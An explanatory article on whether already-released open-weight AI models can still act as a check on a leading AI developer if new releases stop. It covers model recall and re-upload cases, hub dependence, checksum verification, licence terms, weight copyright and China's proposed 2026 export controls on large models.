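# What already-released open-weight AI models can still check after new releases stop

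## What would it mean to rely on models that have already been released?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters the public can download, keep and run on its own hardware. Most of the strongest systems are available only through their developers' servers. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic send requests to the company's servers but never hold the model, so the company can raise the price or end the service. Meta helped to popularise open-weight models with Llama in 2023, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek brought new attention to them with R1 in early 2025, as Scientific American recounts in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

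Some people hope that open-weight models will act as a check on the leading actor, meaning the company or government that controls the most capable AI. A check here is anything that lets others refuse, resist, compete with or expose the leading actor. They reason that if thousands of organisations hold capable models of their own, the leading actor cannot become the only party with AI worth having. This hope usually assumes that new open models will keep arriving. If developers stop releasing them, everyone else will have to rely on the models they have already downloaded.

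### What a release hands over, and what stays behind

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts these billions or trillions of weights until the model predicts the text well. The final weights hold much of what the model has learned. Running the finished model, called inference, requires the weights and a program that applies them to new input, but not the training text.

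Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, shows how large these models can be. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (here, the same thing as weights). K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights are in blocks called experts, and it uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or word fragment. Each step uses about 104 billion parameters, but the rest must stay available because the next token may need different experts. At four bits per weight, the format Moonshot trained the model to use, the weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. That fits on a hard drive from a shop, but running the model is harder than storing it.

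An open-weight release includes the weights and what outsiders need to use them. The licence on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers weights, configuration files, "inference and training code" and documentation. Because this list only defines what the permission applies to, the mention of training code does not prove that Moonshot published the code it used to train K3. The list does not include training data.

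Developers usually withhold the training data, the code and settings of the training run, and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, prefers the term "open-weight" to "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes an exception outside that group, a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code together.

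The safeguards on a developer's servers also do not automatically come with a model's downloaded weights. The French company Mistral warned of this when it released the weights of Mistral Large 4, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian-language site iXBT.

A person who downloads such a model can run it, inspect it, alter it and, if the licence permits, pass it on. But as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, nobody outside the developer can reproduce the training from end to end without the datasets and training code. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that this gap should also make organisations cautious, since they may not know what is in a model. While new releases keep coming, most users can do without the data and code because the developer trains the next model for them. If releases stop,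 users will still have the finished model but not the instructions for making its successor.

### The hope, and two claims inside it

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, expresses the hope in the letter that opens Mozilla's report. He points to a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and to farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. "They own it, and that is the whole idea," he writes. He says Mozilla exists because one company once tried to control how people reached the web and an open community stopped it, and he sees the same attempt under way in AI. Tse and colleagues make a similar point when they list "diffusion of power" among the benefits of openness, meaning that open weights spread the capacity to develop, evaluate and govern AI beyond a small set of powerful countries and laboratories.

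Krikorian also cites a US export order of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to stop serving its model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including Americans, and companies that had built on the model lost it without notice. Krikorian argues that nobody can cut off an open model in this way when it runs on a company's own machine, as @IT reports in *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026).

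Not everyone who accepts the premise likes the conclusion. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in July that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", which he did not mean as praise. But supporters and critics alike tend to run together two claims that need separate arguments:

- *The supply claim.* As long as developers keep releasing open models near the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given time, most of them closed), the leading actor cannot get far ahead of everyone else.
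- *The stock claim.* The models already released are a check by themselves, whether or not any more follow.

Whether a piece of evidence would still hold two years after the last release can help show which claim it supports. The evidence from the June cut-off would still hold. A company with a 2026 model on its own servers could still run that model in 2028, and an order against a different company's service would not affect it.

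Price competition is a much weaker check once releases stop. Lv (2026), in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with Grok 4.6, a closed model from SpaceXAI that appeared at almost the same time. Third-party benchmarks put both in the top tier, and DeepSeek's cost less than one-seventh as much. Lv expects such comparisons to squeeze closed suppliers' prices and margins, which seems right. But this pressure depends on the two products being close substitutes, which they are because open models have lately trailed closed ones by only two to five months, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网. Mozilla writes that the gap "resets every release cycle", so it would stop resetting if releases stopped.

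The permanence of a release can make the supply claim and the stock claim hard to tell apart. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This applies to each model separately, so a developer that has published one model has made no commitment about the next. The supply claim could be true even if every model lost its value within a year, provided a replacement always came. Those replacements would not support the stock claim, which depends on what old models can do.

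### Full and partial halts

In a *full halt*, no developer anywhere releases new open-weight models near the frontier. The *frozen stock* is everything developers released before the halt, in whatever copies survive. A full halt continues even if people publish small models or derivatives (models made by changing another model's released weights), as long as none of these comes near the frontier. A *partial halt* covers only some developers, or only their largest models.

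Meta went through the first kind of partial halt. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, and kept the weights closed; Axios covered the launch in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights and, as Lv reports, said it planned to release the weights of its flagship Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Other developers had kept releasing open models in the meantime. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* names Moonshot and Z.ai, which both made headlines with large open models that summer, so users who did not mind where a model came from lost little from Meta's pause in open releases.

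Alibaba is an example of the second kind, though it was less consistent. It published the weights of earlier Qwen models, kept Qwen3.7 proprietary, and then announced on 19 July that Qwen3.8 would be open again. On 13 August it released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, also with 2.4 trillion parameters, but kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The company promised to make smaller versions available soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

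How sharp a break this was depends on which models count as flagships. Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier, open Qwen flagships. Lv, writing in August, called Qwen3.8 the first model in Alibaba's top "Max" tier whose weights the company had published. If Lv is right, the open flagship was the exception, and Alibaba returned to its earlier practice 95 days later. OpenAI and Google maintain the same split as a standing policy, offering families of open-weight models while reserving their most capable systems for controlled services.

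A closed launch is weak evidence of a halt, because developers often publish the weights some time after the model goes on sale. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and released the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. Tencent took sixteen days with Hy4. By early December, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max had been out for less than three weeks. Its case differs because Moonshot and Tencent had announced that they would release their weights, whereas Alibaba promised only smaller models. Longer delays are harder to classify. Lv thinks SpaceXAI may release the weights of Grok 4.6 after several further versions, based on the company's past practice. That would add to the stock of open-weight models, but it would not interrupt a halt if the frontier had moved well past Grok 4.6 by then.

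New open-weight releases had not stopped completely by early December 2026, although China had made proposals in October that would cover some AI technologies, as Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) mentions.

### The stock in early December 2026

Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, and developers have built over 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网. Only a tiny fraction of public models are near the frontier.

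At least two large releases came after 1 November. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on Hugging Face on 4 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Tencent released the weights of Hy4 on 20 November, as TechNode reported in *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The size and licence of Hy4 are from IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 by 1 November at the latest. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro dates from September, when SiliconANGLE described the series in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

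| Developer | Model | Weights released (2026) | Total parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July | 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 License |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | August | – | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 13 August | 2.4 trillion | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (official version) | 13 August | – | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | by September | – | – |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September | – | – |
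| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | by 1 November | 1 trillion | – |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 20 November | 770 billion | Apache 2.0 |

*A dash marks a detail that the sources named in this section do not give.*

The licences differ in ways that matter mostly to large companies. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use and modify Hy4 commercially. Under the Kimi K3 License, a business that sells access to language models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Very large products must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to purely internal use. K3.1 Pro has similar terms, as Metro Libre explains in *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

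The table also makes the top models look more varied than they are. Two of its nine rows share one base model, because K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 after much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Post-training is the later stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from its bulk data. Most people will also have smaller models than these on their disks. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has roughly a hundredth of the parameters of its larger counterpart, gained popularity faster after its August release than any earlier model on Hugging Face, and Tencent offers a lighter Hy4 flash with about 220 billion parameters.

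Six of the eight developers in the table are Chinese, and Tech.eu, summarising Mozilla's findings, describes the strongest open models as overwhelmingly Chinese. The Chinese government has authority over all six developers, so a full halt to new releases would take fewer separate decisions than one for each of the nine models listed. Meta and Mistral would also have to stop, or fall too far behind to matter.

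## Can released weights be taken back?

A government with authority over a few developers can stop their next releases with a few orders, but withdrawing the models they have already published is much harder because the files are on machines the developers don't control. The NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, concluded in 2024 that restrictions work best on models that developers have not yet widely released, since it is difficult to "un-release" the others. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

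Both statements are only about whether released weights can be recalled. The claim that old models will always be available to download is separate and less certain.

### How one upload becomes many copies

Developers usually release a model by uploading its files to a hub, a website that stores models for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads the files has a full copy that works without any connection to the original. If the developer later deletes its page, new visitors see an error message, but the downloaded copies remain. This is why the NTIA says that developers "cannot rescind access to the weights".

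People who hold copies can also pass them on. The simplest way is to upload the files to the same hub from another account. Another way is BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central server holds the only copy. Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B this way in 2023.

Many users never download the developer's own files. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a growing layer of intermediaries between developers and users. Many of these intermediaries quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits to shrink the file. One such group, lmstudio-community, drew 16.4% of downloads of models created in the last year of the data, while DeepSeek's own account drew 9.6%. If DeepSeek deleted its account, the repackaged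 versions of its models would stay online.

Fine-tuned models spread the original further, because a fully fine-tuned model contains a complete set of weights, most of them close to the original values. It keeps much of what the original had learned, even if every exact copy of the original disappears.

### What happened when companies tried

In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case. The next month, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through several torrents. One person proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

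On 20 March a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository called llama-dl. Users had copied the repository, and GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. Meta also asked Hugging Face to take down a page. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero invited both sides to discuss the request in public and linked to a related discussion about another LLaMA upload. A later commenter found that link dead.

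When GitHub took down the 403 repositories, it mostly removed directions to the weights, since llama-dl offered a script that fetched the files from another server. Meta could not get the torrents removed in the same way, because there was no single host to notify. But a torrent works only while somebody keeps sharing the file, so LLaMA's wide spread in 2023 does not show how easy it is to find a complete original copy today.

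The evidence is better for WizardLM-2, a family of language models that a Microsoft team announced on 15 April 2024. Microsoft deleted it a few hours later. The team, WizardLM, apologised on Hugging Face. It said it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output and would release the model again as soon as possible. By then several people had downloaded the files and uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

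The Hugging Face user alpindale uploaded one of these copies, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*. The upload history shows that alpindale was adding files on 16 April, a day after the release. The copy was still online on 26 July 2026, more than two years later, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Hugging Face's *Quantized model* page describes a compressed version that another user made from alpindale's files. Featherless' *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024) shows that a commercial hosting service also offered the model in May 2026.

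Microsoft's deletion may still have kept one model from the public. The team had announced three sizes of WizardLM-2 but had uploaded only two. It promised the third, with 70 billion parameters, for "the coming days", but Microsoft withdrew the release before the team uploaded it, so nobody outside could have saved a copy.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is a harder test because people had strong reasons to want it gone. Its makers trained it on a database containing links to suspected child abuse images, and Stanford researchers identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. The company Runway removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still public, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a "planned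 deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

A copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 was back on Hugging Face within nine days. Volunteers created the *SD v1.5* page to preserve the model, and the page lists its last update as 7 September 2024. By November 2025 it showed 2.36 million downloads. A second re-upload, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was still online in June 2026.

These re-uploads ranked second and fifth in downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.4% and 1.1% of the total, according to Longpre and colleagues. Their combined 3.5% exceeded the share of DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded model on the list.

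However, the researchers count only downloads of models less than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. The re-uploads counted as new models although their contents dated from 2022, so some of their downloads may have come from such software.

In all three cases, the company that made or published the model lost control of it within days or weeks. But copies of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 reappeared on Hugging Face, which kept hosting them, so neither case shows what would happen if Hugging Face itself wanted to remove a model. All three models were also famous. If an obscure model disappeared and nobody re-uploaded it, journalists probably wouldn't report it.

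The model-sharing site Civitai later banned models that imitate real people, which users had used to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Determined volunteers can evidently save thousands of small models, at least when they can upload them to another hub.

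### How large files change the problem

WizardLM-2 and LLaMA are small by 2026 standards. The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, this gives:

- 2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter
- 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter

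The table compares four models. The download times assume a decent home connection running at a steady 100 megabits per second.

| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Download time | Size at 4 bits | Download time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (largest version) | 65 billion | 130 GB | 2.9 hours | 33 GB | 43 minutes |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 141 billion | 282 GB | 6.3 hours | 71 GB | 1.6 hours |
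| Hy4 | 770 billion | 1.5 TB | 34 hours | 385 GB | 8.6 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 5.2 days | 1.4 TB | 31 hours |

If Moonshot had deleted Kimi K3 a few hours after release, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2, most people on home connections would not have finished downloading it. A server with a connection a hundred times faster would have needed about 19 minutes. Withdrawing a very large model within hours would therefore leave fewer copies, mostly in data centres. It is too late to do this for the models in the frozen stock, since even the most recent large ones had been online for weeks by early December 2026.

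Storage is not much of an obstacle to keeping released weights. The previous section gave parameter counts for five of the nine large models released between July and November 2026. Together, these five have 9.77 trillion parameters, which would take up about 4.9 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, or about 19.5 terabytes at 16 bits. A university department or a keen amateur could keep all five on a few hard drives.

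Sharing the largest models is harder than keeping a private copy. Someone who uploads at 100 megabits per second can send out a 1.4-terabyte model about 23 times a month if they use the connection for nothing else. BitTorrent helps because downloaders also pass pieces of the file to one another, but somebody still has to keep every piece available. So there are likely to be many private copies of these models and few complete public mirrors. The NTIA also noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. That dependence affects how well legal takedown requests work.

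Nobody knows how many complete copies exist. Download counts don't measure this, because a cloud server may fetch a model for one job and delete it an hour later. Longpre and colleagues mention that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads one small, old model as part of its software tests. Thousands of downloads like these may leave no lasting copy.

If only a 4-bit copy of a model published at 16 bits survived, people could still run the model, but they would have a worse starting point for further training. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds off detail that nobody can recover from the smaller file. Kimi K3 is an exception because Moonshot trained it for 4 bits.

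### What could disappear anyway

GitHub told the NTIA that even for content posted publicly online, "the default state is obscurity", and this is true of most open models. Of the 1.88 million models that Longpre and colleagues found on Hugging Face, about 1.03 million had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together they accounted for 2.4% of all downloads. For many of them, Hugging Face may well hold the only copy that anyone could find.

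Little is known about how often models disappear. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports on a random sample of 379 models that was drawn for another purpose. The researchers could not open three of them and thought the owners had deleted or renamed them. Judging by their names, two of the three were derivatives of Google's Gemma. The three make up just under 1% of the sample, but this isn't an annual rate of loss, and the sample included only models with documentation.

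Losing little-used derivatives would matter less if the models they came from survived. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the origins of 109,211 models on Hugging Face and found that 98,436 of them, or 90.1%, were derived from 161 base models. So archiving a few hundred well-chosen models would preserve the starting points for most of the rest.

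It would not preserve the derivatives themselves. To rebuild one, somebody needs the base model, the additional training data and the settings, and many small developers may keep none of these. Some derivatives, such as adapters, are only small files of changes that do nothing without the base model.

Such a derivative can easily be lost, as the Hugging Face page for *WizardLM-2-8x22B-model_stock* shows. Its maker combined the weights of six models, including alpindale's copy of WizardLM-2, and published the recipe but said the full weights would probably not follow. Anyone rebuilding the model from the recipe needs all six source models, which came from five accounts. WizardLM-2 is available only because other people copied it before Microsoft deleted it.

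### Dependence on a few hubs

Even where copies survive, people have to find them, and most start at Hugging Face. Programs often load a model by its address on the site, so they stop working when the page disappears. In aki0327's *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user asks for help because Runway's old page no longer opens, and another user replies with the address of the volunteers' copy. This exchange took place on Hugging Face's own forum, so if the whole site closed, users would lose both the copy and the forum.

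Hugging Face also decides what stays on its site. Stability AI once asked it to take down Runway's upload of Stable Diffusion 1.5, calling the upload a leak of Stability's intellectual property. According to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* thread, Hugging Face flagged the page and reserved the right to disable it, then closed the matter when Stability withdrew the request. Hugging Face also removed several models that generated singing in the Chinese president's voice, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, although China was blocking the site at the time.

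In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. The purchase changes who decides which models the largest hub will carry, but it doesn't affect copies stored elsewhere.

ModelScope, a hub that Alibaba runs in China, is the obvious alternative for Chinese models. *Models Are Codes* (2024) counted 5,749 models there in July 2024 and 752,269 on Hugging Face. A second hub would need only a few hundred base models to keep most of the frozen stock's value, so size is a smaller concern than ownership. Each hub's owner answers to a government, and whether a government can order a hub to drop a model is a legal question.

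Volunteers can fill some of the gap, although their efforts may depend on very few people. The volunteer page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had 2.36 million downloads, listed one team member. Copies made from such pages add some protection. ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is a re-upload of Comfy-Org's archive copy, and as of July 2026 it had been downloaded three times in the previous month. It would have been valuable if the better-known copies had disappeared, but not if Hugging Face had closed, because it was hosted there too.

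### How to tell whether a copy is genuine

People who rely on copies from strangers need a way to check that nobody has altered them, because a familiar name doesn't prove that a copy is authentic. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name and the model's name. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that once an author deletes an account, somebody else can register the same name and upload a malicious file at the old address, as SC Media reported in *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*.

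A checksum, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file, solves most of this problem. If someone changes even one weight, the string changes completely, and with modern methods nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same checksum. Two people can therefore check that their copies of a 1.4-terabyte model match by comparing a few lines of text.

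Comfy-Org uses this method for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It offers two files and describes one as "hash-identical" to Runway's original, meaning that the checksums match. The other file contains the same model at 16 bits per parameter, with some information added at the beginning, so its checksum differs from the original's even though nobody has tampered with it.

To verify Comfy-Org's claim, a user needs the original checksum from an independent source, and Runway's page is gone. Users can avoid this problem with other already-released models by recording checksums while the developers' pages are still up and keeping copies in several places, which takes almost no space.

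A matching checksum proves only that a copy is the same as the original. If the developer's file contained a hidden flaw, every faithful copy will contain it too. Checksums also help less with compressed versions, because quantizing a model with different settings produces a different file. Someone trying to weaken the frozen stock might therefore find it easier to spread altered compressed versions under trusted names than to hunt down the good copies. Users could protect themselves by compressing a verified original, but they would first need enough storage for the full-size files.

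## Can a licence change or a government order end their use?

An organisation with a verified copy of a model on its own servers can run it even if the developer or a government objects, but it may have no legal right to do so. An anonymous hobbyist may not care, but a bank, a university or a newspaper will usually stop using a model once its lawyers advise against it.

A model's licence or a government order can end the right to use it. Developers who chose a permissive licence have given up most of their power to stop people from using the model. Governments have more power, but mainly over people and companies within their jurisdiction.

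### What users can lose under each licence

A licence is a rights holder's permission to do things the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying or adapting a protected work. Some open-weight developers use standard software licences, and others write their own.

Tencent released Hy4, one of the newest large Chinese models, under Apache 2.0. Section 2 of that licence grants copyright permission that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so Tencent can't cancel it if its plans change. Section 3 grants a patent licence, but a user who files a lawsuit claiming that Hy4 infringes a patent loses that licence for Hy4 on the day they file, though they keep the copyright permission.

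DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. The licence grants permission "to any person obtaining a copy" but does not specify how long the permission lasts or whether the owner can withdraw it. This could lead to a dispute, because some legal systems let an owner withdraw a free permission that has no fixed term. A court may refuse to let the owner do this to people who have reasonably relied on the permission, a principle called estoppel in English and American law. A company that built a product on R1 would therefore have a good argument, but users of Apache-licensed models are in a clearer position because that licence expressly makes its permission irrevocable.

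Meta's licences for its Llama models are much more restrictive. Under the Llama 4 Community License, Meta may end the agreement if a user breaches any of its terms, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". The terms include an acceptable use policy that prohibits military use, among other things. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Meta can't end the agreement just because it changes its mind. But it can edit the web page that contains the use policy, and it is unclear whether an edited policy would bind someone who accepted the earlier one.

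Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, a business that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes the limit given in the first section. A small hosting company could therefore lose its permission by growing, even if it has done nothing wrong and the licence hasn't changed. Moonshot could then refuse an agreement or set a high price. The limit doesn't apply to a hospital that runs K3 only for its own staff.

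### Why new terms rarely affect old versions

A licence applies to particular files. A developer can release the next version on stricter terms, or keep it closed as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, but the permission that came with the previous version stays the same. It can change only if the developer reserved the right in that licence to change the terms later.

Developers can also replace the licence text on an existing model's download page. Later visitors will see only the new terms and may find it hard to show that the older ones ever applied. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to each page, but that history is lost if the page is deleted. Anyone who stores weights for the long term should keep the licence and a dated record of the download alongside the weights.

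Software companies have changed their terms like this several times. In August 2023 HashiCorp announced that future versions of Terraform, a widely used program for managing cloud servers, would have a licence that prevents competitors from selling it as a service. Other companies took the last version under the old open licence and continued developing it under the name OpenTofu. The Linux Foundation adopted the project in September, and OpenTofu's first stable release followed in January 2024. That April, HashiCorp accused OpenTofu of copying code from a newer, restricted version of Terraform, but was not trying to take back the old version. OpenTofu denied the accusation.

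In March 2024 the database company Redis also moved to more restrictive terms. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a continuation of the last open version with support from Amazon and Google. Like the MIT licence, the old Redis licence (three-clause BSD) has no clause on revocation. Large companies were still willing to build on it, and Redis did not try to withdraw it. This is some evidence that the lack of a revocation clause in the MIT licence is a small risk in practice.

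The comparison is weaker for AI models in two respects. First, Redis contained code from many outside contributors who held rights in their own parts, so the company could not have revoked everyone's permission by itself. A model usually comes from one developer, which holds whatever rights exist in the weights. Second, the programmers behind Valkey had the Redis source code and could keep improving it, whereas people with old weights usually lack the data and code that produced them.

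### Does the developer own anything to license?

Copyright may not protect weights. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and an algorithm, not a person, sets the value of each weight. A developer could reply that its staff chose the data, the architecture and the training method, and that the weights express those choices. The European Union has a separate right for people who invest heavily in assembling a database, but it is unclear whether a list of weights would qualify. Meta claimed copyright over LLaMA in a 2023 takedown notice to GitHub, but such a notice does not establish that the copyright exists.

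If copyright protects weights, everyone who copies them needs permission, including someone who got them from a torrent. The Apache and MIT licences give that permission directly to whoever holds a copy, so it makes little difference who supplied the file. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a restrictive licence is only a contract. It binds people who agreed to it, perhaps by clicking a button on the download page, but the developer would struggle to enforce it against anyone else.

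Users of Apache-licensed models are therefore in a strong position whether or not copyright protects weights, because the licence irrevocably grants any copyright permission they need. The uncertainty matters more for Llama and Kimi K3, because a ruling that copyright doesn't protect weights would free many of their users from conditions they now follow.

A developer also can't license rights that belong to someone else. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because its weights did not store them. Both were first-instance rulings. If other courts follow Munich, a publisher could sue a company that hosts an old model, and an Apache licence from the developer would be no defence. Hubs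 and hosting companies would be the obvious targets because they are easy to find and have money.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed, in Announcement No. 48, adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The AI part has 23 entries, six of them prohibitions and 17 restrictions, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The entry that matters most for open models restricts the core technology of large models, including weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture design, and methods of speeding up training and inference.

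A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of these tests:

- *Training computation.* The developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵, or a fifth of the threshold.
- *Size.* It has at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above this line on 20 October, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.
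- *World-leading level.* It ranks in the global top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, number of calls, safety, training efficiency or another such measure. The draft does not name an organisation whose ranking counts.

Only the size test clearly covers current Chinese flagships. Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, which need less computation to train than their size suggests. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could avoid the size test by building a model with just under 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test might still cover that model.

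A model's ranking will fall as it ages. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the ranking at the time of export counts, so a model that has dropped out of every top ten no longer meets that test. A model's parameter count does not change with age, so Kimi K3 will still have 2.8 trillion parameters however outdated it becomes. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced but has not set a schedule.

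The draft explicitly excludes models that are already available. A ministry spokesperson said the controls would not cover technology that had entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means, according to the ministry's questions and answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). "Public domain" here means publicly available, not out of copyright. K3's weights appear to fit the exclusion easily, since Moonshot published them on 27 July, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that week.

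New open releases above the thresholds would need a licence, but the ministry says it would issue these automatically. It calls the procedure 即报即出, which roughly means that the export can go ahead as soon as the company files the paperwork. Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies. The draft prohibits the export of models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, so these would not qualify. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which models these are, since developers rarely publish their training data.

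Most of this is still a proposal, but one duty, registration, took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue is in force, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of it, and the ministry can add other situations. They must also register transfers that they had begun but not completed by 16 October. They must supply information including the recipient, the destination country and the expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). An open release has no single recipient and may have no price. ChinaTalk notes that the form also has a field for exports without a contract, where open releases may belong.

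At least two developers seem to have treated open releases as subject to registration. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, less than a week after the announcement. State media had an obvious interest in making the process look painless, however. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size threshold, on 4 November.

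Consultation closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted by the Korean law firm Yulchon on 1 December, treats the scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, calls the announcement a consultation draft. Both firms may have written their notes some weeks earlier.

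### Fine-tunes, updates and unpublished parts

The ministry's basic test is whether a restricted technology moves out of China. The table applies this test to Kimi K3 and its possible successors, assuming the final rules match the draft.

| What happens | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A French company runs the K3 weights published in July | No licence needed | Ministry's exclusion for public technology |
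| The company fine-tunes those weights in France | No licence needed | Inference: no technology leaves China |
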